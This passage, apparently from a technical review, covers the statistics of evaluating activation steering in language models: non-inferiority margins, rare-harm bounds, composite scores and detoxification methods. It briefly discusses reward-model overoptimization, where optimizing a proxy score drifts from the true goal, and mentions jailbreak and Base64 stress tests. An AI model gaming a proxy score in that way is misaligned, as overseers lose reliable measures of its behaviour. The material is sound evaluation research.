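Halving the margin quadruples the number of questions needed. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) notes that this number grows without bound as the true difference approaches the margin. Steering strong enough to be useful often reduces ability somewhat, so it is safer to assume a small loss than none when choosing the number of questions.

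These figures use a 90% interval. With the stricter 95% interval that Raj used, 1,550 becomes about 1,960. This larger requirement helps explain why so many of Raj's cases failed at the one-point margin. If 10% of answers changed, a harmless vector tested on 1,500 MMLU questions would pass only about 23% of the time at that margin, compared with about 96% at a three-point margin.

Researchers can estimate c from the data they used to choose the steering strength. It is never quite zero. When Kübler's group reran the same model, or moved it to different hardware or software, 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers changed between right and wrong. In compressed versions of the model, 4% to 13% of answers changed.

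Miller suggests that a new benchmark have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a three-point difference takes 969. The example uses a variance of 1/9 for the differences between the models, but the assumptions Miller gives for it produce 1/12, which would lower the answer to about 730. With either variance, detecting a smaller difference takes more questions.

If questions are scarce, sampling several answers to each one helps up to a point. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because that changes the model under test and can make the scores more variable.

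Kübler's group save computing time by dropping questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong in ten slightly randomised runs. For one compressed model, this removed almost half the questions but only about a seventh of the answers that compression had changed. Dropping these questions is riskier when testing steering, which might make the model get questions wrong that it gets right in every randomised run. It also changes the meaning of the margin, because a two-point loss on the full benchmark would be a larger loss on the remaining questions.

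### Poor tests make steering look harmless

Adding questions doesn't fix an insensitive test. Suppose a judge wrongly marks a random 20% of each model's answers. A true loss of five points will then appear as a loss of about three, and more questions will narrow the interval around three without correcting the error.

Medical regulators have long worried about this. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) warns that sloppy work biases a trial towards finding the new drug non-inferior. In a trial that looks for a benefit, the same sloppiness makes success less likely. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes a three-group trial of the new drug, the established drug and a placebo as scientifically ideal. If the established drug doesn't beat the placebo, the trial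 probably couldn't have detected a difference between the two drugs either.

A steering study can add a similar check with little extra work by including a model known to be damaged. The strength sweep already provides candidates. If a strength that visibly harms written answers doesn't lower the benchmark score, a good score at a lower strength is weak evidence that the model kept its ability.

### Zero harmful answers

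Suppose a steered model gives no harmful answers to 100 harmful requests. The usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova warn against such formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025). They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a simple Bayesian interval.

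If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in 100 independent tries is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. At p = 3% that chance is about 5%, so a test that finds none can't confidently rule out rates below about 3%. As a rule of thumb, zero events in n tries gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of 3/n. For 100 tries, a two-sided 95% interval reaches about 3.6%. Getting the one-sided limit down to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 requests with no harmful answers.

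A service that receives 10,000 such requests a day could therefore pass the 100-request test and still give close to 300 harmful answers a day. The 3% limit also holds only if the judge notices every harmful answer. If the judge misses 40% of them, the limit rises to 5%.

Showing that steering reduced a rare harm takes even more data. Suppose the unsteered model gives harmful answers to 3 requests in 1,000, and steering prevents all of them. In the exact one-sided test that Kübler's group use, at least five answers must improve and none get worse, because five changes would all be improvements by chance only one time in 32. To have an 80% chance of finding at least five requests that the unsteered model answers harmfully, the researcher needs to test about 2,240 requests.

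### Answers that aren't independent

Suppose a researcher samples ten answers to each of 100 questions. Survey statisticians measure how much such repetition inflates the variance with the design effect,

1 + (k − 1)ρ

where k is the number of results per question and ρ is the correlation between results from the same question. If k is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5. The 1,000 answers are then worth only about 180 independent ones, and ordinary error bars are 2.3 times too narrow.

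The same applies when researchers reuse questions for several steering goals, as Sprejer and colleagues did with 171 questions and 14 goals. Here too, averaging within each question first solves the problem. Miller also gives a formula for groups of unequal size:

(1/n) √( Σ over groups (Σ within the group (dᵢ − d̄))² )

Here dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference. The formula sums the deviations within each group before squaring them, so that errors in the same direction aren't treated as independent. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found clustered standard errors about three times as large as ordinary ones.

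Different questions can also share a source, which makes the score less reliable. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on problems made from templates by changing details such as the numbers. Between draws of 100 problems, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Similarly, Goyal and Daumé ran 2,500 jailbreak tests, but a conclusion about jailbreaks in general rests on the 25 jailbreak prompts they used.

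Clustered error bars become unreliable when there are few sources. With ten templates, Qiu's 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Using a correlation estimated from earlier data raised this to between 93% and 98% for tests of single-attempt accuracy. Researchers who lack such data should collect more sources before more variants.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, favours explicit statistical models of benchmark scores. These models can estimate how hard each question is and how much of the variation in scores comes from each source.

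Results also vary with the examples used to build the steering vector. Testing one vector on enough questions can support a claim about that vector, but a claim about the method needs several vectors, each built from different examples, because another sample might have produced a more damaging one. For one comparison of ordinary language models, *Equivalence testing and run-count design* estimates that showing equivalence within one point would take 705 training runs per method, but rebuilding a steering vector takes little compute.

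### Many tests at once

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure described earlier limits false alarms when researchers test many behaviours. The Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and stricter, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

Both corrections make real effects harder to detect. Suppose steering increases flattery by three standard errors. A single test would detect this about 85% of the time. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 tests, the chance falls to 39%, even though the effect is the same size. Ong and colleagues treat every side effect that fails their corrected test as zero. This is reasonable for mapping overall patterns, but it doesn't show that steering leaves those behaviours unchanged.

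A missed side effect is often worse than a false alarm, which leads only to another test, so it makes sense to look for damage without correcting for multiple comparisons, then retest whatever turns up on fresh prompts. Kübler's group take a similar approach when they combine benchmarks. They flag a model if any of three tests finds a loss at the 5% level, which in theory allows a false-alarm rate of up to 15%. But a correction is essential for claims of benefit, such as when someone tests a vector on 50 kinds of harm and reports the three that fell.

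Non-inferiority tests need no correction for multiple comparisons if the claim is that steering preserved every ability on a list fixed in advance. A vector that does too much damage to one ability still has to pass the test for that ability, and has at most a 5% chance of doing so. But with ten independent benchmarks and 80% power on each, a harmless vector would pass all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes about 3,340 questions per benchmark instead of 1,550.

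A researcher who reports only the benchmarks that passed needs to correct for multiple tests. *PRISM* (2026), a steering study, makes five equivalence claims and uses 98% intervals for them instead of the usual 90%.

### Who should set the margin?

Statistics can't determine how much loss is acceptable. The FDA treats this as a clinical judgement, with an upper limit based on how much good the existing treatment does. In one case, the established drug for heart attacks cut deaths by 2.6 percentage points, or 2.1 on a cautious estimate. The agency decided that a new drug had to keep at least half of the cautious figure, so the margin of acceptable loss was 1.05 points.

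A developer could reason similarly. Suppose the unsteered model scores 80% on a task and a cheaper model scores 74%. With a margin of six points, steering could remove the better model's whole advantage and still pass. Requiring the steered model to keep at least half the advantage gives a margin of three points. But the EMA points out that a large benefit doesn't make a large loss acceptable, so someone still has to work out the consequences of the extra errors. Three more wrong answers per hundred may be tolerable in a pub quiz but unacceptable for drug doses, so a model used for both needs a separate margin for each.

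The EMA recommends consulting experts in the field or patient representatives when choosing the margin. For a steered model, that would mean people who rely on the ability and people who would suffer from the harm. The team that built the vector shouldn't decide alone, because a looser margin makes its work more likely to pass. In a talk on clinical trials, Phillips set out the criticism that margins are essentially arbitrary and in practice are the largest loss that funders, reviewers and regulators will accept. Publishing the reasons for a margin before the test won't remove the disagreement, but it lets readers apply their own margin.

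Setting the margin after seeing the results defeats its purpose. *PRISM* added its seven-point margin afterwards, at a reviewer's suggestion, and properly labels the analysis exploratory. If nobody set a margin in advance, researchers can still report the largest loss the data don't rule out, which is 4.8 points in the 500-question example. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports limits of this kind and states that they don't establish equivalence. EMA also rejects margins chosen to suit the available sample. A test too small for an acceptable margin can't support a claim of no degradation.

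#### Looser margins for grave harms

A larger loss can be justified when steering prevents something terrible. Suppose steering lowers accuracy by three percentage points, adding 30,000 wrong answers per million requests, and prevents one grave harm over the same million. It is worthwhile if that harm is more than 30,000 times as bad as a typical wrong answer. That is plausible for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, but not for a rude remark.

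The regulators differ on how to allow for this. The FDA accepts that a larger margin may be justified if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as better safety. EMA doesn't let applicants use an assumed advantage to loosen the margin when they plan a trial. It prefers to keep the usual margin, test the advantage separately and weigh the two results afterwards. EMA's approach seems better suited to steering, because the gravest harms are usually rare, which makes a reduction in them hard to demonstrate. A developer who loosened the margin first could have a measurable loss of ability and no evidence of any benefit.

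Even a proven safety benefit justifies a loss of capability only if no other method achieves the same benefit with a smaller loss. In O'Brien's tests on Phi-3 Mini, a written safety instruction protected against attacks at least as well as the stronger steering did, and it barely lowered the MMLU score. There was no reason to choose steering on those two measures, however serious the harm it was meant to prevent.

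## Why is a single score not enough, and how should several be combined?

After measuring harm, ability and side effects, a developer still has to choose one setting, and different ways of combining the same scores can favour different settings. In this invented case, three settings of a steering method remain:

| | Harmful answers | Accuracy | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20% | 80% | 95% |
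| Setting A | 2% | 60% | 50% |
| Setting B | 8% | 79% | 94% |
| Setting C | 5% | 74% | 90% |

Judged on harm alone, A is easily the best, even though half its answers are incoherent. Before averaging the three columns, the developer subtracts harm from 100 to get harmlessness, so that higher is better in every column.

| | Equal weights | 80% of the weight on harmlessness | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
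| Unsteered | (80 + 80 + 95) / 3 = 85.0 | 64.0 + 8.0 + 9.5 = 81.5 | – |
| Setting A | (98 + 60 + 50) / 3 = 69.3 | 78.4 + 6.0 + 5.0 = 89.4 | 20 points |
| Setting B | (92 + 79 + 94) / 3 = 88.3 | 73.6 + 7.9 + 9.4 = 90.9 | 1 point |
| Setting C | (95 + 74 + 90) / 3 = 86.3 | 76.0 + 7.4 + 9.0 = 92.4 | 6 points |

B scores highest with equal weights, and C scores highest when harmlessness gets 80% of the weight. Only B passes a rule that allows accuracy to fall by at most two points (ignoring the confidence interval a real test would need). A developer who picked the rule after seeing the scores could justify any of the three.

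### Weighted averages

Suppose the developer gives harmlessness some weight and splits the rest equally between accuracy and coherence. Not steering is best if the weight on harmlessness is below about 8%, B is best from there to 60%, C is best from 60% to 90%, and A is best above that. Two people who would set the weight at 20% and 50% can still agree on B, so these ranges are more useful than a single average.

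Equal weights aren't neutral, because the scale of each score also acts as a weight. The developer could just as reasonably measure harmlessness as the share of the unsteered model's harmful answers that steering removes. That share is 90% for A, 60% for B and 75% for C, which changes the equal-weight averages to 66.7, 77.7 and 79.7, so C now has the highest average. Dividing by the starting rate of 20% makes each percentage point of harm count five times as much as before.

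An average can also hide near-total failure on some tests. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) steered sentiment, personality and language style at three levels of detail. On Gemma 2 9B, the difference-in-means method had an average combined score of 1.98 out of 4 over nine tests. It scored between 2.68 and 3.10 on the six broader targets, such as sounding more enthusiastic, but never above 0.14 on the three that required a particular word or phrase, such as "hooray". Similarly, a safety vector could have a respectable average if it stopped most insults but no weapons advice.

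### The harmonic mean

The combined AxBench score from Wu and colleagues is the harmonic mean of three scores, each 0, 1 or 2, for concept (C), instruction (I) and fluency (F),

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that expresses the concept clearly, barely relates to the instruction and reads well gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/1 + 1/2) = 1.5. If it doesn't relate to the instruction at all, it gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 1.33. A strong effect therefore can't make up for broken or irrelevant text.

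Using a combined score instead of the concept score alone can change which method wins. In one of Xu's sentiment tests on Gemma, a trained vector called RePS beat a prompt with three examples on the concept score, 3.27 to 2.97, but lost on the harmonic mean, 3.21 to 3.35. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) reports a larger gap between the two kinds of score. Steering with its directions scored 0.78 for concept relevance, but only 0.20 on a similar harmonic mean. However, the researchers picked the best steering strength separately for each figure, so the two figures don't describe a single set of answers.

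A low harmonic mean doesn't show what went wrong. Sparse autoencoders, for example, averaged only 0.165 on AxBench. A vector too weak to have any effect and one that wrecks the text would both score near zero, but they need opposite remedies. The cause may also lie in an earlier step. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found that sparse autoencoders came close to LoRA on AxBench when a supervised procedure selected and labelled the features, so the earlier low score was partly due to how Wu's group chose the features.

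The formula also treats its three parts as interchangeable. An answer that only hints at the concept but is otherwise perfect gets 1.5, the same as the barely relevant answer above, even though these are very different failures for a safety vector.

The judge's definition of success matters even more. AxBench instructs its judge to rate how far an answer relates to the request "in terms of topic, regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". A fluent answer that names the wrong capital of Australia could therefore get full marks for both instruction and fluency. So could "I can't help you bake a cake", because it is on the topic of the request. If a researcher used this scheme to score a refusal vector, with refusal as the target concept, a model that refused everything could get a perfect score.

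The judge's ratings are also noisy. In Wu's check on 30 answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.58 with human scores, about the same as the human raters' agreement with one another (0.57).

### Pass-or-fail gates

A gate sets a minimum that no gain elsewhere can offset, as the two-point rule did for accuracy. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, built a whole benchmark this way. They argue that in practice nobody will reset the steering strength for every new kind of prompt, so they choose one strength per method on separate calibration data and keep it fixed. The method then faces three gates:

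1. Control: the model must give the target answer an average probability of at least 0.70, which must be at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy on the target behaviour must rise by at least five points, and the effect must not vary much between inputs.
2. Utility: average accuracy on four ability benchmarks may fall by at most two points.
3. Robustness: in the worst of six stress tests, the probability of the target answer must stay at or above 80% of its normal level.

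The stress tests assign the model a role, give it a competing rule, relabel the options, translate the question into Chinese, encode it in Base64 (which turns text into a string of letters and digits), or rebuild the steering vector from less data.

Ding's group tested four methods on eight behaviours but gave full verdicts only for refusal, with two methods on four models. CAA is contrastive activation addition, and ITI here adds a direction found by a linear probe.

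| | Probability of target answer | Rise from steering | Change in ability | Lowest share kept under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, CAA | 0.77 | 0.12 | +1.5 points | 66% |
| Llama 2 7B, ITI | 0.77 | 0.12 | −11.3 | 66% |
| Llama 2 13B, CAA | 0.75 | 0.08 | −0.5 | 64% |
| Llama 2 13B, ITI | 0.75 | 0.08 | −6.0 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CAA | 0.66 | 0.04 | −1.8 | 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ITI | 0.65 | 0.03 | −7.3 | 75% |
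| Gemma 7B, CAA | 0.58 | 0.16 | +0.3 | 83% |
| Gemma 7B, ITI | 0.64 | 0.22 | −5.3 | 72% |

All eight combinations failed the control gate, so none passed all three gates. CAA passed the utility gate on every model, while ITI failed it on every model. Only CAA on Gemma passed the robustness gate.

That one pass for robustness is misleading. Under Base64, the probability of the target answer on Gemma fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is no better than guessing between two options. It passed because 0.48 is 83% of 0.58. On Llama 2 7B, CAA did slightly better under Base64, at 0.51, but failed because it started from 0.77. Any method that starts at 0.625 or below can pass this gate even if its score under stress falls to chance.

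The failures are just as fragile. Base64 produced the lowest result for all eight combinations (tied with another test in one case), and seven of the eight would have passed without it. With Base64, the probabilities were all close to 0.5, for both refusal and hallucination, so these older models may have been unable to read the questions. An unsteered run on the encoded questions would help to settle this, but the published results don't include one.

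A gate on an average can hide a larger loss on one benchmark, just as the average itself can. CAA passed the utility gate on Qwen with a mean loss of 1.8 points, although it lost four points on GLUE, one of the four benchmarks. Ding's group also set their thresholds by choosing values that seemed conservative given the development results. That is less arbitrary than choosing them on the test data, but it doesn't show how a two-point loss would affect users.

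The way the strength was chosen probably made the utility gate harder to pass. The formal rule picks whichever strength has the greatest effect on the target behaviour, regardless of how it affects ability. ITI might have passed at a lower strength, though with a weaker effect on the target behaviour.

The benchmark's main limitation is that every test is multiple choice, including those for refusal, so even a pass might not carry over to written answers. The tests also seem small. Most accuracies for target behaviours are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 questions per behaviour, too few to measure a five-point rise reliably.

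### Trade-off curves

Researchers can plot the target effect against its side effects at every strength in the sweep, instead of combining the scores into one number. One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. In the opening example, B would dominate a fourth setting with 9% harmful answers, 78% accuracy and 93% coherence, so the developer could drop that setting without deciding how to weight the measures. None of A, B and C dominates another, so the developer would still have to choose among them.

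A plot shows only the kinds of damage that its axes measure. In two of its three domains, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* measures quality by the lower of fluency and adherence to the prompt, so a good score on one can't make up for a poor score on the other. For AxBench, it plots the concept score against fluency alone, which doesn't penalize a fluent answer that ignores the question.

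The same work also tightens its quality requirement step by step. This barely affects methods with weak effects, because their answers already meet the stricter standard. A strict quality gate can therefore favour a method that hardly steers, unless the comparison also requires a minimum effect.

#### SteerScope

SteerScope, a benchmark that Yang and colleagues published in October 2026, is the broadest comparison of this kind. It tests 23 methods on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B using 15 measures: one for how clearly an answer expresses the target concept, eleven for side effects, one for how well the effect transfers to other languages, and two for how much a method depends on its training data. The side effects include loss of knowledge, mathematical ability and fluency, as well as social bias, false refusals and compliance with harmful requests.

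Some steering methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's A-PSR, which acts on every layer, beat prompting on AxBench's overall score. But when Yang's group considered all eleven side effects, no activation-steering method produced stronger expression of the target concept than prompting without also causing larger side effects.

Their figures for the 2B model suggest why a method can win on one score and lose its advantage on a wider set. The first three columns use AxBench's scale of 0 to 2. The last column shows the share of the improvement in overall score that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish.

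| | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain kept in other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR makes answers express the concept more than prompting does, but it also makes them much less relevant to the question. FLAS, which trains a network to move activations towards a concept described in words, reduces relevance even more. Difference in means has a third of prompting's effect and larger losses.

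A-PSR can reach a stronger effect than the prompt did, but the stronger effect comes with a drawback. Someone who needs that effect may accept the drawback, so these results don't show that prompting is better for every purpose.

Yang's group divide each loss by the full range of its scale and average the eleven results to get a single figure for side effects. A-PSR's figure on the 9B model is 0.12. That could mean a loss of 12% of the range on every measure, or 66% on two measures and none on the other nine. Gains also cancel losses. The equal weights are a serious problem for a safety team. If a model refused every harmful request before steering and answered all of them afterwards, with no other change, its figure would be 1/11, or 0.09, which is better than A-PSR's.

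Yang's group tested whether the weights matter by recalculating the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all possible weightings were equally likely, no method beat prompting on both effect and side effects in at least 99.8% of draws for each model. When they put most of the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B model. So the main result doesn't depend on equal weights, but a developer who cares almost entirely about one or two measures has roughly a one-in-ten chance of finding a method that beats prompting on both effect and side effects. Changing the weights also can't account for side effects outside the eleven measured, such as flattery.

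SteerScope has other limits as a guide to safety. Both models are small and date from 2024. As in AxBench, the methods have to add general concepts to answers rather than prevent harmful ones. The template for the prompting baseline includes an instruction to mention the concept even when that "doesn't directly answer the question", and the template for training examples allows answers that aren't fully coherent. Some of the lost relevance therefore comes from these templates, and a vector that steers away from harmful answers might lose less.

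Yang's group chose some steering strengths using the evaluation prompts. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the trade-off curves use every strength. Where it does matter, it favours steering over prompting. The choice of layer is less favourable to steering, because the single-layer methods all steer layer 20 and some might do better at another layer.

Researchers can use even a small set of prompts both to choose a steering strength and to score it, if they rotate which prompts are held out for scoring. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) split 16 opening phrases into five groups, chose the strength with the best harmonic mean on four groups, and scored it on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been held out once.

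### When the score becomes the goal

Testing on separate prompts keeps lucky results from inflating the final score, but it doesn't correct for a judge's bias. Wu's group used the same judge to choose the steering strength and to grade the final answers. If that judge scores a certain kind of awkward sentence too highly, it will do so on new prompts too, and the chosen strength will look better than it is.

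This is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus an error, and examines the highest-scoring options. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is slight. The top scores are too high, but they still tend to come from good options. If very large errors are more common than very large successes, the top scores come mostly from errors, and among those options a higher score can go with a worse result. Strong steering may well produce the second situation, because it creates odd text that a classifier can badly misjudge.

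There is experimental evidence of such a reversal, though it comes from training, not steering. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), one reward model (a model that scores answers) stands in for human judgement, and the language model is optimised for the scores of a second, less reliable one. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), as the language model moved away from its starting point, the first reward model's score rose and then fell, while the second's kept rising. Increasing the steering strength also moves a model further from its starting point, so a falling harm score isn't enough reason to keep increasing the strength.

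A single score is most likely to mislead when the same classifier is used to build the steering vector and to grade the results, because the vector also picks up the classifier's mistakes. For example, a classifier might flag 100 of every 1,000 texts, of which 60 are toxic and 40 are harmless discussions of religion. If steering stopped only those 40 discussions, measured toxicity would fall by 40%, even though the model wrote as many toxic texts as before.

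To avoid filtering and grading with the same classifier, Welbl and colleagues rejected toxic outputs with one they had trained themselves and graded the rest with Perspective. But in a second method, they filtered the training data with Perspective because it matched the final test most closely. Together, the two methods lowered the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries from 44% to 1% on non-toxic prompts. Human raters had also seen toxicity fall, so the score still had some value. At 1%, though, it had almost no room to show further improvement, and the model had become worse at predicting text, especially text by and about marginalised groups.

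A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) steers models away from toxicity, scores their outputs with Detoxify, and checks one configuration with Perspective. The two tools ranked the outputs almost identically. But Detoxify was trained on public data from Jigsaw, which also makes Perspective, so both may make the same mistakes. Human ratings, or a classifier trained on different labels, would be a stronger check.

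Researchers can also start optimizing for a benchmark. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026), which introduced FLAS, follows AxBench's procedure and uses its harmonic mean as the primary measure of success. In SteerScope, FLAS kept the smallest share of its gain in other languages among the 13 methods compared, though one result can't show that optimizing for AxBench caused this. SteerScope also found that methods with trained interventions, which do well on AxBench, tended to have better trade-offs than training-free methods. AxBench's score still separates strong methods from weak ones, but it has become a poor way to decide whether the strongest methods are better than a prompt.

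### A summary for making decisions

Reporting only separate scores isn't enough either, because a developer has to ship one setting and a page of 15 results doesn't determine which. Choosing B over C means judging that five points of accuracy and four of coherence matter more than three points of harm, whether or not anyone writes that judgement down. Ding's group also argue for a short verdict because a method has to be controllable, useful and robust at the same strength, and readers can easily miss that it isn't when the results are in separate tables.

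The weights should depend on how people will use the model. The harm and accuracy percentages apply to different requests, so an average of the percentages alone can't show whether B or C is better for a given use. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. Over a million requests, choosing C instead of B prevents 30 harmful answers and adds about 50,000 wrong ones, or about 1,700 wrong answers for each harmful one prevented. If one request in ten is harmful, the ratio falls to 15. These figures leave out the loss of coherence. B is probably right for a homework helper that gets few harmful requests, and C for a service under constant attack.

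A defensible way to combine the scores starts with pass/fail limits on losses that the developer won't accept whatever the benefit. The developer sets these before the test, with a separate limit for each important ability and each grave kind of harm, since an average could hide a failure in one. Harm must also fall by a minimum amount, so that a vector with no effect can't pass. The developer can then choose among the settings that pass by their expected consequences, and report over what range of assumptions the choice stays the same.

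A report should give the separate scores next to the verdict, so that a reader who disagrees with the weights can work out a different answer. The scores need confidence intervals and the matching results for the unsteered model and a good prompt. For setting B, the summary might read: "Harmful answers fell from 20% to 8%, accuracy from 80% to 79%, and coherence from 95% to 94%. B stayed within the two-point limit on accuracy loss. If harmlessness gets between 8% and 60% of the weight, and accuracy and coherence split the rest equally, B is the best option." The summary should also name the classifier or judge behind each figure and say whether anyone used it to build the vector or choose the strength.

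## Which steering methods have been shown to cut harm at little cost?

The best evidence that steering can reduce harm without making a model much worse comes from studies of toxic language. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) used their method, LinEAS, to steer four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They built the intervention from only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. They tested the steered models on the 2,546 prompts of Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), which are drawn from real conversations. The share of answers that a classifier flagged as toxic fell by 35% to 70%, depending on the model. MMLU accuracy fell by less than one point on every model, and perplexity on 20,000 Wikipedia sentences rose by less than 5%.

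The statistics in the earlier section support the MMLU result, because the full benchmark has about 14,000 questions. If steering changed 10% of the answers, a measured loss of one point would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.5 points, which is within a two-point margin. LinEAS also used the same steering strength on all four models, although the researchers chose which type of layer to steer after comparing results.

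Contrastive activation addition, a cruder method, did far worse in the same tests. Applied at every layer of DeepSeek 7B, it cut toxic answers from 18.6% to 0.3%, but perplexity rose above 1,000 and MMLU accuracy fell to 23%, about what guessing would give. Applied only at the middle layer, it barely changed toxicity on any of the four models. The newer methods are designed to reduce toxicity without this damage, either by changing less of the activation or by steering only on text that needs it.

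### Changing less of the activation

Ordinary steering shifts every text's activation by the same amount. LinEAS gives each number z in the activation its own scale ω and shift b:

z′ = ωz + b

Suppose one of these numbers takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on three toxic texts, and 1, 2 and 3 on three neutral ones. The means differ by 2, so ordinary steering subtracts 2 and produces 0, 2 and 4. The mean now matches that of the neutral texts, but the values are too spread out, with 0 and 4 outside the neutral range. With ω = 0.5 and b = 0, LinEAS produces exactly 1, 2 and 3.

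LinEAS finds ω and b by sorting the toxic and neutral values and reducing the squared gaps between values of the same rank. It trains the changes to all layers together, so each change accounts for those in earlier layers. An optional penalty leaves most activations unchanged. On Qwen 7B, changing about 1% of activations cut toxicity about as much as changing them all, and perplexity and MMLU improved slightly.

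In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steer between 5 and 36 attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A typical model in their study has 1,024 heads. For each head, they estimate the probability that a text would be toxic with the head's signal and not toxic without it, then steer the heads with the highest estimates. The estimate depends on assumptions about what else influences the heads, and they don't claim that it fully identifies the causes of toxicity.

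The choice of heads seems to matter. In one version, which builds a new vector for each prompt from similar examples, steering the chosen heads lowered Llama 3 8B's average toxicity score from 0.250 to 0.173. Steering random heads lowered it only to 0.245, and shuffling the non-toxic examples left it at 0.248.

The loss in capability was larger than with LinEAS. Across four models and three sets of prompts, the average toxicity score fell by 10% to 49%. At the settings used for most of those results, accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by 3.5 to 5.5 points, which exceeds a three-point margin on every model. Wang and colleagues call the loss minimal, citing Llama 3's drop from 51.4% to 48.4% with 18 heads steered. But their main Llama results come from steering 36 heads, which lowered the score to 46.7%.

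Two people also rated answers to 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. The share of toxic answers fell from 24.0% to 18.4%, a difference of about three answers. Both raters had co-written the paper, and 60 prompts are too few to confirm the reduction.

### Steering only when the text calls for it

Conditional steering adds a detector, or gate. The version that Lee and colleagues built, called CAST, is either on or off. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use a gate that can be partly open. Their method, DSAS, trains a simple classifier at each layer on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. For each token, the classifier gives a value g between 0 and 1, and the new activation is

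h′ = (1 − g)h + g × (the steered activation)

The token gets 90% of the change if g is 0.9 and 10% if g is 0.1. DSAS can be combined with most steering methods, including LinEAS and contrastive activation addition.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues steered a model away from mentioning bananas and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With ordinary steering, the model began writing about computer code. With DSAS, it continued the fairy tale, even at twice the steering strength. This is a single prompt, but it shows the kind of damage that a gate is meant to prevent.

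*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) points out that CAST and DSAS still change every number in the activation once the gate opens. GAPS adds a gate for each number. It leaves alone any number that doesn't reliably differ between toxic and neutral texts, and steers the others only when their current value is more likely for a toxic text than for a neutral one.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the toxic mean was (4, 3) and the neutral mean was (2, 2). If toxic and neutral values are equally spread out, the cut-offs lie halfway between the means, at 3 and 2.5. The steering vector from toxic to neutral is (−2, −1), and adding all of it would move an activation at (5, 2) to (3, 1). GAPS changes only the first number, because the second is already below its cut-off, giving (3, 2). GAPS doesn't move an activation at the neutral mean.

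On Gemma 3 4B, DSAS alone cut toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5%, and adding GAPS cut them to 0.5%. Fereidouni and colleagues tuned one threshold on the same test, but the tuning can't explain much of the gain, since all five values they tried gave rates between 0.4% and 0.7%.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, do without a separate detector. They multiply the activation by a learned matrix Δ and add the result:

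h′ = h + λΔh

Here λ is the steering strength. AlphaSteer chooses Δ so that Δh is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to a refusal vector r for harmful ones. Suppose three harmless prompts produce the activations (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4), and a harmful one produces (5, 3). Adding r times half the difference between the two numbers leaves the harmless activations unchanged and adds exactly r to the harmful one. AlphaSteer finds such a rule in thousands of dimensions by looking for directions in which the harmless activations have almost no component.

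The guarantee covers only harmless prompts that resemble the examples. A new harmless activation at (4, 3) would get half the refusal vector. The method therefore needs a broad sample of ordinary requests.

AlphaSteer is the only one of these five methods designed for dangerous requests rather than toxic language. Sheng and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks, harmless requests that sound dangerous, general instructions and mathematics. They report that models steered with it refused more disguised harmful requests than models steered with other methods, and largely kept their abilities.

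### How a gate moves the trade-off curve

A gate is useful if the model loses less ability for the same reduction in harm. The table shows four points from the DSAS experiments on Qwen2.5 1.5B. The underlying steering method is inference-time intervention, which adds a direction found by a linear probe.

| | Toxic answers | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5% | 13.65 | 60.8% |
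| No gate, weaker | 16.5% | 13.95 | 59.8% |
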